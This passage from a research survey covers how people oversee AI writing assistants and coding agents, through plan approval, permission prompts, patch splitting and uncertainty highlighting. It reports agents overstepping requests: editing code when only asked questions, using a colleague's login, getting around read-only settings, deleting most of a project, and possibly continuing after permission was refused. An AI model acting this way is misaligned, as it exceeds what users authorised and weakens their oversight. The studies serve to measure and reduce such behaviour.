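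Part of this link may run in the other direction. The assistant continued whatever the participant had just typed, so someone already writing about addiction would have received more suggestions about addiction. The researchers acknowledge that the analysis is not strictly causal. Random assignment gives firmer support for an overall effect, since participants with favorable and critical assistants wrote about different topics, but that comparison includes the suggested text they accepted.

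Interviews with 19 other people who used a similar assistant, reported in *Reactive Writers*, show how a rejected suggestion can still have an effect. The suggestion first draws the writer's attention away from the sentence they were planning. The writer then asks whether they agree with it, which takes less effort than thinking of something to say. Finally, they adapt it by adding an example from their own life or changing the wording, but usually keep its main idea. One participant deleted "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society" because they weren't sure the good outweighed the bad, which weakened the claim but kept the assistant's argument.

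The suggestions influenced even participants who disagreed with them. Two participants who disliked a suggestion wrote arguments against it, so the suggestion still determined their subject. Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". This participant later recognized that the suggestions had introduced the topics of fake news, mental health and harassment, which they had not planned to cover.

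In the interviews, two participants said they had read the suggestions in full for roughly the first four sentences, then trusted the assistant enough to press Tab without reading the whole sentence. Usage logs can't provide this kind of admission. The participants had checked a few suggestions, found them acceptable and inferred that the rest would be too, much as a user of a document editor might after one successful round trip.

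Participants still felt in control because they could always reject a suggestion or change it later. One participant noticed that they had moved away from their initially neutral position but was comfortable with this for the same reason.

The assistants in these experiments were much more one-sided than most real ones are likely to be. In Jakesch's experiment, 86% of the complete sentences the assistant suggested supported its assigned side. People also had mixed views on the topic, and nobody measured whether the change in attitude lasted. A milder slant would probably have a smaller effect per session, but people may use a writing tool every day.

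Researchers could directly test whether rejecting suggestions protects people from being influenced by them. They would show suggestions to one group with the accept key disabled, show none to another, and compare the groups' attitudes afterwards. If the first group's attitudes still shifted, letting people accept text in smaller pieces would not solve the problem, and the remaining options would be to show fewer suggestions or make them less one-sided.

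## Agent plans and permission requests

A writer can delete an unwanted suggestion before anyone else reads it, but when an agent sends emails, spends money or deletes files, the user's best chance to object is before it acts. Some agents show a plan and wait for approval before they start. Many also pause during the run to ask permission for a single action, such as running a command or making a payment.

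### One approval for five steps

Suppose the developer of the invoice function has fixed the loop. They now ask an agent to find the invoices that the bug skipped, save them to the database and tell the accounts team. The agent proposes a plan:

1. Compare the invoice list with the database to find the missing invoices.
2. Save the missing invoices to the database.
3. Email each affected customer a copy of the invoice.
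4. Check that the totals now match.
5. Send the accounts team a short summary.

The developer didn't ask for step 3, and some of those customers may already have paid. If the interface offers only "approve" and "reject", clicking "approve" authorizes the emails along with the four steps the developer wanted.

If the agent instead asks before each action, the developer can refuse just the emails, as long as the prompt makes clear that the action would send them. But the prompt might show only that the agent wants to run a script called finish_import.py, which both saves the invoices and sends the emails. The developer must then accept or refuse the whole script, so the unwanted step is again bundled with a wanted one.

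A plan outlines the task but usually leaves out the exact recipients or amounts, and the agent may depart from it later. A permission prompt shows the exact command, often without the reason for it or what comes next.

Executed steps are harder to undo than lines of text. Deleting step 3 from the plan after the run does not reverse its effects, because the customers already have the emails and some may have paid twice.

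Damage to files can be just as permanent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Where a report made clear whether recovery was possible, 31% of the harms were easy to undo, 29% took substantial effort and 40% were unrecoverable. People are probably more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a file they restored in a minute, so the unrecoverable share of all mistakes is likely lower. The paper proposes a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them. This would make file changes about as easy to remove as text, but the agent could still send an email or read a password, and neither can be undone.

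### Reviewing a plan before it runs

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people get better results when they can correct an agent's plan, its individual actions or both. The study divided 248 participants into four groups: one could edit the plan, one could check each action during the run, one could do both, and one had to accept whatever the agent did. The six tasks were exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a television repair, changing an alarm, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. All the tasks ran in a simulation, so no real money was at stake.

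Some participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. Splitting mattered because the agent turned each main step into exactly one action, so a step that described two actions could lose one of them. During the run, participants in the step-checking groups could let a proposed action proceed, give written feedback and get a new proposal, or choose the action and fill in its details themselves.

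User involvement helped repair faulty plans and mistakes during the run, so the agents completed tasks better. But it did not improve people's judgment of when to trust the agent. The researchers asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome, and counted the answer as well calibrated if the participant trusted a plan that experts had given the top rating or distrusted one with a lower rating. Participants who edited plans were no better calibrated than those who didn't, and He and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking plans misled them.

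Involvement also took more mental effort and left people less confident in their decisions. In some tasks, users' edits made the plan worse, so a plan editor can let users remove steps they need as well as ones they don't want.

All three of the study's high-risk tasks came with faulty plans, and all three low-risk tasks came with correct ones. If people were warier of making a credit card payment than of setting an alarm, this pairing would have made them look better at spotting faults than they were. The study also measured whether plans and actions were correct, but not how often users noticed and deleted a step they hadn't requested.

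The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models. Newer agents make fewer planning errors, so users have less to repair and more opportunity to make a good plan worse. The trust result may apply better to newer agents, since a stronger model's faulty plans should look at least as plausible, but this is a guess until someone repeats the experiment with a current agent.

### How often agents exceed the request

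The value of reviewing plans and permission prompts depends on how often they contain something the user didn't want. Qu and colleagues built a benchmark of 500 scenarios to measure this. Each scenario pairs a harmless request with an environment that offers chances to overstep, such as a forgotten credentials file. To check that the scenarios could separate careful agents from careless ones, they ran three scripts in each one, ranging from cautious to reckless, and kept the scenario only if the reckless script triggered violations that the cautious one avoided.

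They then collected about 7,500 runs from four agent products, using the same three models in each product and some additional models. No user reviewed the actions, so the results show what agents do when nothing stops them. The table gives the share of runs with at least one overeager action.

| Agent product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
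| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The product affected how often agents overstepped more than the model did. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in about one run in 90 inside OpenHands and in more than one in four inside Claude Code. Qu and colleagues attribute the difference to permission design, since OpenHands tends to ask before continuing while the other three products tend to proceed. OpenHands also completed the most tasks (74.8%, against 69.9% to 73.5%), so doing less work doesn't explain its lower rate. However, the products also differ in other ways, including their built-in instructions and tools, and the OpenHands rates leave out runs that timed out.

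These rates come from situations designed to tempt an agent, so they don't describe ordinary work. They are probably also a little high, because a person who rechecked 50 runs agreed with about three-quarters of the violations that the automatic rules had flagged and found none that the rules had missed. All the false alarms came from one type of scenario, but that type was among the most frequently flagged.

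Agents can overstep much more often when the prompt doesn't say what the user has authorized. For each of 76 scenarios, Qu and colleagues wrote two versions of the prompt that were identical except that one explicitly stated what the user had authorized. Without that statement, the rate of overstepping rose from 0% to 17.1% for GLM-4.6 in Claude Code, from 3.9% to 15.8% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 3.9% to 21.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. Real users rarely write such statements, so a benchmark that includes them will make agents look safer than they are.

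The increase from 0.0% to 17.1% is best read as an upper bound. When the researchers also varied the prompt's style, the complexity of the files and other features, the effect on GLM-4.6 fell to 2.6 percentage points.

#### When a question gets treated as an instruction

The benchmark's scenarios are artificial, and capable models sometimes notice that they are in a test. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* instead starts from 100 real coding sessions from SWE-chat, each cut off partway through. A second AI model played the user for up to three more exchanges, steering the session towards one of three situations. The researchers tested three models this way, for a total of 900 audits. An AI judge compared the continuations with other real sessions and rated them about as realistic as the sessions they came from.

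In one situation, the simulated user only asked questions, such as how to deploy the program or why a function was slow. Under the audit's rule, neither a question nor a critique gives the agent permission to change anything. "How would you add the retry logic?" is a question, while "could you add the retry logic?" is a polite request. Someone who asks why a function is slow wants a diagnosis and may disagree with it, so an agent that responds by rewriting the function makes the decision for them. Reading files and running tests don't count as violations. If the user has already told the agent to carry out a plan, a question partway through neither cancels nor extends that permission.

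Kimi K3 broke this rule in 31 of 100 audits, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one case, the user asked Kimi K3 why it had chosen a "silent fallback instead of failing the run", the same pattern as the invoice function's error handling. The model agreed with the criticism and edited three files, adding a change the user had never mentioned.

Plan approval does not protect the user here, because they never asked for work that needs a plan. A permission prompt for file edits could still alert the user to the change, unless they had already approved edits for the whole session.

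The judge applied the rule strictly. A human checker agreed with it in 7 of 10 cases, and all three disagreements were about edits to comments or documentation that did not affect the program. After weighting the sample, the researchers estimated that a human would confirm only 55% of the flagged cases. Readers who care only about working code should therefore discount the rates considerably.

The other two situations gave very different rates. Models used a colleague's login without permission in 1 to 6 of 100 audits. They usually got around a read-only setting on a file they needed to edit, though a written rule against doing so stopped two of the three models completely. On a general overeagerness scale from 1 to 10, about seven in ten audits received the lowest score. Together with the benchmark, these results suggest that how often agents overstep depends on the product, the wording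 of the request and, above all, whether the work puts an obstacle or a temptation in the agent's way.

### What people do with permission prompts

A permission prompt can stop an unwanted action only if someone reads and understands it. Of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 105 involved a failure of user review. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for permission, a setting users call "YOLO mode". In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. A few reports involved both.

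Uninformative prompts typically show a command without saying what it does to the user's files. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. In one example, Codex asked to run a long line of code that replaced a word in a file. The user could choose to stop being asked about "sed -i", a command that edits text inside files. With that one click, the user would also accept edits that did not exist yet, in files they hadn't thought about.

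Some users turned off safeguards that interfered with a task. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The reports can't show how risky automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many people use it without trouble. They also don't show that a permission prompt would have prevented the 80 harms, since the users might have approved the actions anyway.

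Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked practitioners directly. They interviewed 18 people who use agents in software work and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers:

| How respondents handle permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
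| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

Practitioners seem to focus their limited attention sensibly, on actions that could do damage. They also consider whether an action fits the task, and 67.3% said they were less likely to allow one that doesn't. But these are self-reports from volunteers, and the true share who skim is probably higher.

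One interviewee called careful reading exhausting. Another said that it defeats the purpose of a fast tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing the same kinds of request.

An agent can use a permission to do more than the user asked. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed other projects as well. Another gave full permission and got extra files and an edited README. Neither agent broke a technical limit, because each permission was wider than the request.

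Refusing a request can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests while debugging, and the agent then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals. A user who refuses a command may object to that command or to the whole approach, and current prompts don't let them say which.

### Rules written in advance

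People who tire of making the same decision repeatedly could make it once by writing a permission policy. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this approach with two alternatives. Each of the 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of 18 actions, covering email, a trip to the airport and the paperwork afterwards. The assigned tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

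Participants used one of three permission systems:

- **Approval of every action.** The participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **AI review.** An AI model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven overreach actions.
- **User-written rules.** Before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

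Yan expected the rules to give people stronger control, but they blocked the least overreach.

| | Approval of every action | AI review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent, including setup | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than AI review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Required actions mostly went ahead in all three groups, so none of the systems stopped overreach by blocking everything.

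Assignment to groups was not fully random, because Yan later recruited extra participants for the rules group only. Among the participants who were randomly assigned, the gaps were slightly larger (25.0 and 19.0 points), but only 16 of them had used rules.

#### Why the rules blocked so little

The rules left most decisions to the participants, who chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. Participants had therefore just approved about nine in ten of the overreach actions that ran.

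People with rules were also more likely to approve each of the seven overreach actions when they saw a prompt for it:

| Overreach action | Approval of every action | AI review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
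| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |

Part of this difference arises because people who chose "never" for a category didn't see its prompts, so more permissive participants answered them. But that doesn't explain all of it. Even if every action blocked by a "never" rule counts as a refusal, 60.4% of overreach went ahead in the rules group, compared with 40.3% when every action needed approval. Participants who had written rules may have felt that they had already made the important decisions, but this is speculation because the experiment didn't record their reasons.

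"Ask" was sometimes a reasonable choice. Three of the categories contained both required and unwanted actions, so a firm rule would have either blocked required actions or allowed unwanted ones. "Never" rules did block 11 actions that the tasks required. In the private information category, however, every action was overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing the tasks required. Only 10 of 35 participants chose "never" for that category, while 23 chose "ask". They couldn't have known in advance that every action would be overreach, which makes it hard to write rules before the work starts.

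An approved overreach action may be one the user wants. Almost everyone was happy for the assistant to call the airport, and someone might be glad of $12 insurance they hadn't thought to request. Yan asked participants beforehand what they would want in such cases. Their later outcomes matched those preferences about 75% of the time with approval of every action and 74% with AI review, and the rules did no better. The blocking rate measures how well each system held the agent to its assigned task, which overlaps only partly with giving people what they want.

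The rules reduced prompts by about seven per person but didn't reliably save time, because setting them up took roughly 31 of the 128.8 seconds. On a second day with the same rules, people would skip the setup and might save about 45 seconds compared with approving everything, if they behaved the same way.

AI review looks like the best compromise in this experiment. It produced the fewest prompts, took the least time and blocked nearly as much overreach as requiring approval for every action. But the model made its 18 decisions in advance and happened to refer every overreach action to the user. If a reviewer missed some of these actions, they would run without anyone seeing them.

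Participants felt equally in control with all three systems. They also had nothing real at stake, since the bank account and messages belonged to nobody. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% of practitioners said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. These practitioners are more technical than the participants, but it may matter just as much that they were describing a policy rather than answering a permission prompt.

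### Why more prompts can mean less attention

Adding a permission prompt can reduce safety, because people have limited time to supervise an agent and each new prompt takes attention from the others. A run of harmless requests can also make people less watchful. Mostly sound drafts may have had the same effect on the physicians who missed errors in replies to patients.

An invented example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose an agent takes 30 actions, one of them unwanted, and the user will spend 60 seconds in total on prompts. Suppose also that a user who looks at the unwanted action for t seconds has this chance of recognizing it:

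1 − e^(−t/10)

If the agent asks about all 30 actions, each prompt gets two seconds and the user catches the unwanted action 18% of the time. If it asks only about the five riskiest, each prompt gets 12 seconds and the user catches the unwanted action 70% of the time if it is among them. Asking about five is better as long as the unwanted action is among them more than 26% of the time, so the agent or its software has to be reasonably good, but not perfect, at picking out risky actions.

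Yan's results fit one part of this account, since people who received more prompts spent more time overall but less on each one. Dividing total time by the number of prompts gives about 7.9 seconds per prompt for people who approved every action and 12 seconds for those with AI review. But the AI reviewer removed most of the easy cases, so the remaining prompts may have taken longer because they were harder to decide.

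The experiment does not show that fewer prompts lead to better decisions. People with AI review saw little more than half as many prompts but still approved slightly more overreach (46.1% against 40.3%). Eighteen prompts in a few minutes may be too few to cause fatigue. The evidence for fatigue comes mainly from self-reports by people who have used agents for months.

Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Like a high retention rate, this figure doesn't show whether anyone read what they approved. This is a problem for tools that learn from past approvals when to stop asking. If a user spent one afternoon clicking through prompts to meet a deadline, the tool would treat those approvals as standing permission.

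## Interfaces for accepting and checking smaller pieces

Like permission prompts, interfaces that break a bundle into smaller pieces give users more decisions to make without giving them more time. Designers have responded with tools that split the bundle so users can refuse part of it, mark the parts most likely to need attention, or help users check individual changes.

### How small the pieces are

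Suppose an agent's patch for the invoice bug contains the corrected loop, new error handling beside it, a test file and documentation edits. The unit of acceptance determines which of these changes the developer can refuse.

| Unit | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| Word (completions only) | Stop before the error handling, but not skip over it |
| Hunk | Refuse the documentation edits one by one, but not the error handling, which shares a hunk with the loop fix |
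| File | Refuse the test file, but nothing inside the invoice file |
| Whole codebase | Take everything or nothing |

*VibeJam* (Balepur, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser-based platform on which researchers can study people building websites with a coding agent. The platform shows users every added and removed line, but its buttons let them accept or reject only a whole file or the whole codebase. A user who dislikes one line has to rewrite it by hand, ask the agent to change it, or reject all the agent's changes to that file. The website preview includes the agent's changes before the user accepts them, which makes it easy to judge a whole set of changes by how the page behaves.

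Five experienced programmers said VibeJam resembled commercial tools, and 13 students used it to build 22 game websites. All participants had the same buttons, so these studies can't show whether they would have decided differently with smaller pieces.

### Reviewing changes together or apart

The most relevant experiment predates coding agents. Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, asked 28 developers and students to review about 100 lines of changes to a small Java game. Some of the changes gave one of the game's enemies new behavior, and the rest reorganized code that all the enemies shared. Half the participants received everything in one pull request, and the other half received two, one for each purpose. The researchers had planted three bugs, so the maximum score for each group of 14 was 42, counting each participant's finds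 separately.

| | One mixed pull request | Two separate pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs found | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time | 853 s | 802 s | 0.66 |

Separating the changes reduced false alarms but did not measurably help reviewers find bugs. The reduction in false alarms would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for the four comparisons in the table. Screen recordings showed that people with separate pull requests opened more of the related files, which may explain why they were less likely to mistake sound code for a bug. Results were more favorable in an earlier experiment by Tao and Kim, where participants answered review questions more accurately, and in about the same time, when the changes were separate.

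Participants in Di Biase's experiment looked for bugs in two changes that the project might want. They did not have to notice that one change was unrequested, or decide whether to accept one without the other. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the main benefit of splitting a bundle, which is that the user can easily refuse part of it. It also used a fairly small patch that a person had already divided sensibly. An agent's patch can be several times longer, and software would usually have to divide it.

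### Changes that only work together

People mix unrelated changes in one commit too. *Atomizer* (2026) cites estimates that between 11% and 40% of commits do this, and is one of several tools that try to separate the changes automatically. *AtomicCommitBench* (2026) tests whether coding agents can separate changes by sorting the hunks of a finished patch into a sequence of commits.

Some changes cannot be separated without breaking the program. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, give an example with three edits to a program that keeps a list of storage systems and the name of the default one:

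- Edit A changes how much the program writes to its log.
- Edit B replaces "local" with "sqlite" in the list.
- Edit C changes the default from "local" to "sqlite".

If the user accepts B without C, the default refers to an entry that is no longer in the list, and the program crashes as it loads. Accepting C without B causes the same crash, because "sqlite" isn't in the list. The user can refuse A, but must accept or refuse B and C together. An interface with a separate button for each hunk would offer two choices that break the program.

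Jiang and colleagues built a tool, RucTangle, to avoid this. An agent groups the edits by purpose and proposes an order. RucTangle applies the groups one at a time and checks after each that the project's tests still load. If they don't, it tries a different order. If that fails, it asks the agent to regroup the edits, up to twice, and finally merges neighboring groups until the check passes. The researchers compared RucTangle with other ways of splitting patches, using 131 patches written by Claude Opus 4.6. A typical patch changed seven files and contained 21 hunks.

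| How the patch was split | Average number of pieces | Patches that loaded after every piece | Tests that broke along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hunk | 29.7 | 62.6% | 32.4% |
| By file | 11.2 | 72.5% | 20.9% |
| Atomizer | 7.5 | 73.8% | 20.7% |
| RucTangle | 8.6 | 100% | 1.7% |

Splitting by hunk, the finest method tested, left more than a third of the patches unable to load at some point. RucTangle avoided this with far fewer pieces, but took four and a half minutes per patch on average.

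RucTangle still doesn't let a user choose pieces freely. It checks the program after the first piece, then after the first two, and so on. A user can stop partway and know that the tests will load, but RucTangle doesn't check what happens if they skip the third piece and keep the fourth. Eight pieces allow 255 possible selections, and RucTangle checks eight of them.

The grouping also depends on how the agent interprets each edit's purpose. If it treats the new error handling as part of fixing the invoice function, it will put both in one piece, perhaps labeled "fix invoice saving". A misleading label can also do harm. In one run, an AI model trying to repair a bug repeatedly doubted a correct fix because it conflicted with the description of an earlier change.

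Jiang and colleagues tested whether splitting faulty patches into pieces helped AI models repair them. The test involved no human reviewers. Four of the six models repaired more patches when given RucTangle's pieces, one did no better, and one did slightly worse. The models were also told which piece had probably introduced the fault, so splitting alone may not account for the improvement.

### Marking the parts that vary

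A user with eight pieces still has to decide which ones to read closely. *R-U-SURE?* (Johnson, Tarlow and Walder, 2023) proposes marking the parts of a code suggestion that the user is most likely to change. Because the user's exact intent is unknown, the method samples several other completions from the model and treats each as a guess at that intent. The user probably wants a part that appears in nearly all of the samples, but if a part appears in only some, the method marks it as uncertain or leaves it out.

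The method scores a marked suggestion *s* against each sample *g* by working out how someone who wanted *g* would have to edit *s*. In the paper's simplest version, the utility is

u(g, s) = unmarked tokens kept − unmarked tokens deleted + 0.7 × marked tokens kept − 0.3 × marked tokens deleted

A marked token earns less when it is right, because the user spends time checking it. It costs less when it is wrong, because the user is ready to delete it. Text that the user has to add counts as zero. With K samples, the method looks for the markings that give the highest average:

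(1/K) × [u(g₁, s) + u(g₂, s) + … + u(g_K, s)]

Each extra token doubles the number of possible markings, so a computer can't try them all. R-U-SURE instead finds the best markings for each sample separately, then repeatedly adjusts the scores to bring those markings towards one shared answer.

The invoice function can illustrate this if the loop fix, the database call and the new error handling each count as one token and the model produces five samples, including the suggestion itself. All five contain the loop fix and the database call, so each scores 1 if unmarked and only 0.7 if marked, and the method leaves them unmarked. If two samples contain the error handling, leaving it unmarked scores (2 − 3) / 5 = −0.2 on average. Marking it scores (2 × 0.7 − 3 × 0.3) / 5 = 0.1, so the method marks it. The table shows how this changes with the number of samples.

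| Samples with the error handling | Unmarked | Marked | Left out | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0 | Leave it out |
| 2 of 5 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | Mark it |
| 3 of 5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | Mark it |
| 4 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | Show it unmarked |
| 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 | Show it unmarked |

With these weights, the method marks a token when between 30% and 70% of the samples contain it. In their experiments, Johnson and colleagues used a more complex utility that also accounts for the code's structure. They report a better tradeoff between correct and incorrect predictions than with methods based on token probabilities.

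### Do highlights help programmers?

A simpler way to mark code is to highlight the tokens the model gave a low probability. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared this with highlighting the tokens that programmers were likely to edit. To find the likely edits, the researchers had nine programmers correct faulty completions, with six working on each, and highlighted the tokens that at least four of the six had changed. They then gave the same completions to 30 other programmers, who each solved three short Python problems, one without highlights and one with each kind. Both kinds covered about the same amount of code.

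| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per problem | 9.28 min | 9.58 min | 8.61 min |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Highlighted tokens kept | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Other tokens kept | 79.3% | 80.9% | 87.1% |

Highlighting low-probability tokens brought no benefit. A model can assign a low probability to a variable name because many names would work, so these highlights often fell on correct code. Programmers were significantly faster with highlights on likely edits than with highlights on low-probability tokens, but the speed gain over no highlights was not quite significant. The differences in tests passed were not significant either. A ten-minute limit cut off many participants, which may have hidden larger effects.

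The experiment gives little sign that highlights made people careless about the rest of the code. The 87.1% in the last row of the table covers only unhighlighted tokens, while the 79.3% also includes the tokens most in need of correction, so the gap doesn't show that people trusted code more when it had no highlight. By a rough calculation from the published averages, the same unhighlighted tokens would have survived about 87% of the time without any highlights.

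Results from one problem weakly suggest that they might. Deleting the single highlighted token was enough to pass the tests but left a bug that the tests missed. Three of nine people with likely-edit highlights submitted code with this bug, as did two of eleven without highlights. The three were faster, averaging 6.8 minutes compared with 7.5, but these groups are far too small to support a conclusion.

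The likely-edit highlights were also better than a real tool could expect to produce, because they came from people who had already corrected the very same code. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, tried to predict which lines of new code would need editing. They used a small model to estimate a probability for each line, and measured the estimates with the Brier skill score:

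skill = (B_ref − B_model) / B_ref

Here B_model is the average squared gap between the estimated probability and the outcome (1 if the line needed editing, 0 if not). B_ref is the same quantity when every line's estimate is the overall share of lines that needed editing. If 10% of lines need editing, B_ref is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Gros and Devanbu reached a skill of about 0.2, which would reduce that error to 0.072. These estimates are useful, but a tool that relied on them would still highlight many good lines and miss many bad ones.

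Other researchers have tried to make the marks more informative. *TokenScope* (2026) links a model's uncertainty to the structure of the code, so that a user can see which parts of a program are fragile. *HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) lets the user click a highlight to see alternatives the model considered, each with a short explanation. Choosing an alternative rewrites the code that follows.

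Eighteen people, mostly students, completed two security-related tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary completion tool. Their code contained 31% fewer vulnerabilities with HiLDe (2.67 per person compared with 3.89), but they took about twice as long to accept a suggestion (76 seconds compared with 36). This study is the best evidence that marking can reduce harm. However, the researchers chose tasks that would lead the model to write insecure code, and HiLDe's alternatives and explanations may have mattered more than its highlights.

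HiLDe didn't help with every flaw. In a task that restricted the program to one folder, participants using HiLDe often chose a safer way to check the file path, but all of them left a gap that an attacker could exploit with a link to another folder. One person using the ordinary tool closed the gap after reading the documentation. A list of alternatives may encourage people to pick the best option shown instead of looking further.

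### Additions the model is sure about

Marking uncertainty cannot reveal an unrequested addition that the model makes every time. In the example above, R-U-SURE leaves the error handling unmarked once four of the five samples contain it. Taking more samples would not help the user decide whether *this* program should have error handling, because it would only measure more precisely how often the model adds it. Models may well make such additions consistently. If they treat repair requests as requests for robust code, as Zhu and colleagues suggest, most samples will contain the same extra checks.

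Predicting edits has a related weakness. Gros and Devanbu count code as correct if it passes hidden tests, and look for the smallest change that makes failing code pass. If code passes with an unrequested addition in it, the addition is treated as code the user wanted, and a predictor trained on these examples would learn to leave it unmarked.

Anaya González and colleagues noticed a similar problem with security. Models often assign high probability to popular functions that are unsafe for the task, because those functions are common in their training data. HiLDe therefore uses a second model to assess how much each alternative would change the program's behavior, and gives more weight to important choices. In principle this could highlight the decision to catch an error, provided that the model's alternatives included not catching it. The study didn't test unrequested additions.

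### Checking edits one at a time

A tool can also check whether a change adds something new, regardless of how confident the model is. *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) presents InkSync, a text editor built at Salesforce that checks edits for new facts. When a user asks InkSync's chatbot to improve a draft, the suggestions appear in the draft as separate edits, with inserted and deleted words in different colors. The user can accept or dismiss each one.

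If an edit adds information that was not in the draft, InkSync warns that the information is unverified. The user can then click "Verify" to get a list of relevant web searches. A separate audit view highlights all the AI-written text that remains in the finished document. The system only has to detect whether information is new, which is much easier than judging whether it is true. In a sample of 200 edits, GPT-4's labels matched a human's 97.5% of the time.

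Laban and colleagues tested the warnings on 35 people who were customizing emails for a travel agency. The researchers secretly told the chatbot to include subtle factual errors in about half of its suggestions. Without warnings, participants kept 23.4% of the inaccurate edits out of their emails. With warnings and the verification tool, they kept out 43.5%. When another participant then audited the finished email, the two people together caught 73%.

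Even without the warnings, participants could accept or dismiss each edit separately, yet they let through more than three-quarters of the errors. Splitting the output into pieces they could refuse individually was not enough. The warnings and searches nearly doubled the share of errors that participants caught, but they still missed more than half.

Participants verified suggestions about twice per email, taking 44 seconds on average each time. They accepted 0.6 fewer errors per email as a result, so avoiding each error took roughly two and a half minutes of checking. That may be worthwhile when half of the suggestions are wrong. If only one in 20 were wrong, the same checking would catch about a tenth as many errors, and each would take about 25 minutes. Participants also seem to have done the task without warnings first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

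The warnings can also miss changes in certainty. They cover new information, and changing "may" to "will" adds no new fact for a search engine to check. A checklist like the one Kaliutau gave to AI judges might catch such changes, but InkSync did not include one.

Programmers could use a similar warning for edits that change behavior the request didn't mention. Goel and colleagues tested a model audit that comes close to this, but it missed nearly two-thirds of the unneeded code.

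### When an AI reviewer enlarges the patch

Checking by an AI model can itself produce unrequested additions if the model's comments lead to further edits. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) describes a system in which one agent writes code, a second reviews it and a third criticizes the review. The first agent revises the code once the two reviewing agents agree.

One task, based on an issue in the astronomy library Astropy, was to add a new option for writing tables to a file. Working alone, the agent produced a 24-line patch that passed the hidden tests. In the version with reviewers, the reviewing agent asked what would happen if the user read a table separately. The issue hadn't mentioned reading, but the critic did not object that the question was out of scope. The agent added a new reading function and removed an existing setting. The patch grew to 32 lines and failed the tests.

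The agent treated the question as an instruction, much as Kimi K3 did when simulated users asked it about its code. A human reviewer who asked the same question might have accepted "that's a separate issue" as an answer.

Overall, review still raised the share of the 500 tasks the agent solved from 71.6% to 75.2%, though with review it used about four and a half times as many tokens. Review can also make patches smaller. In a task from the plotting library Matplotlib, the critic directed the agent to the source of the bug, and the resulting patch of about 20 lines passed where a 45-line patch had failed. Qiu and Gill don't report how often review enlarged a patch, and a test suite would miss any enlargement that did no visible damage. They suggest adding a critic to check scope. A simpler precaution would be to show the user the reviewer's comments and let them decide which ones the agent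 should act on.

### Combining the three approaches

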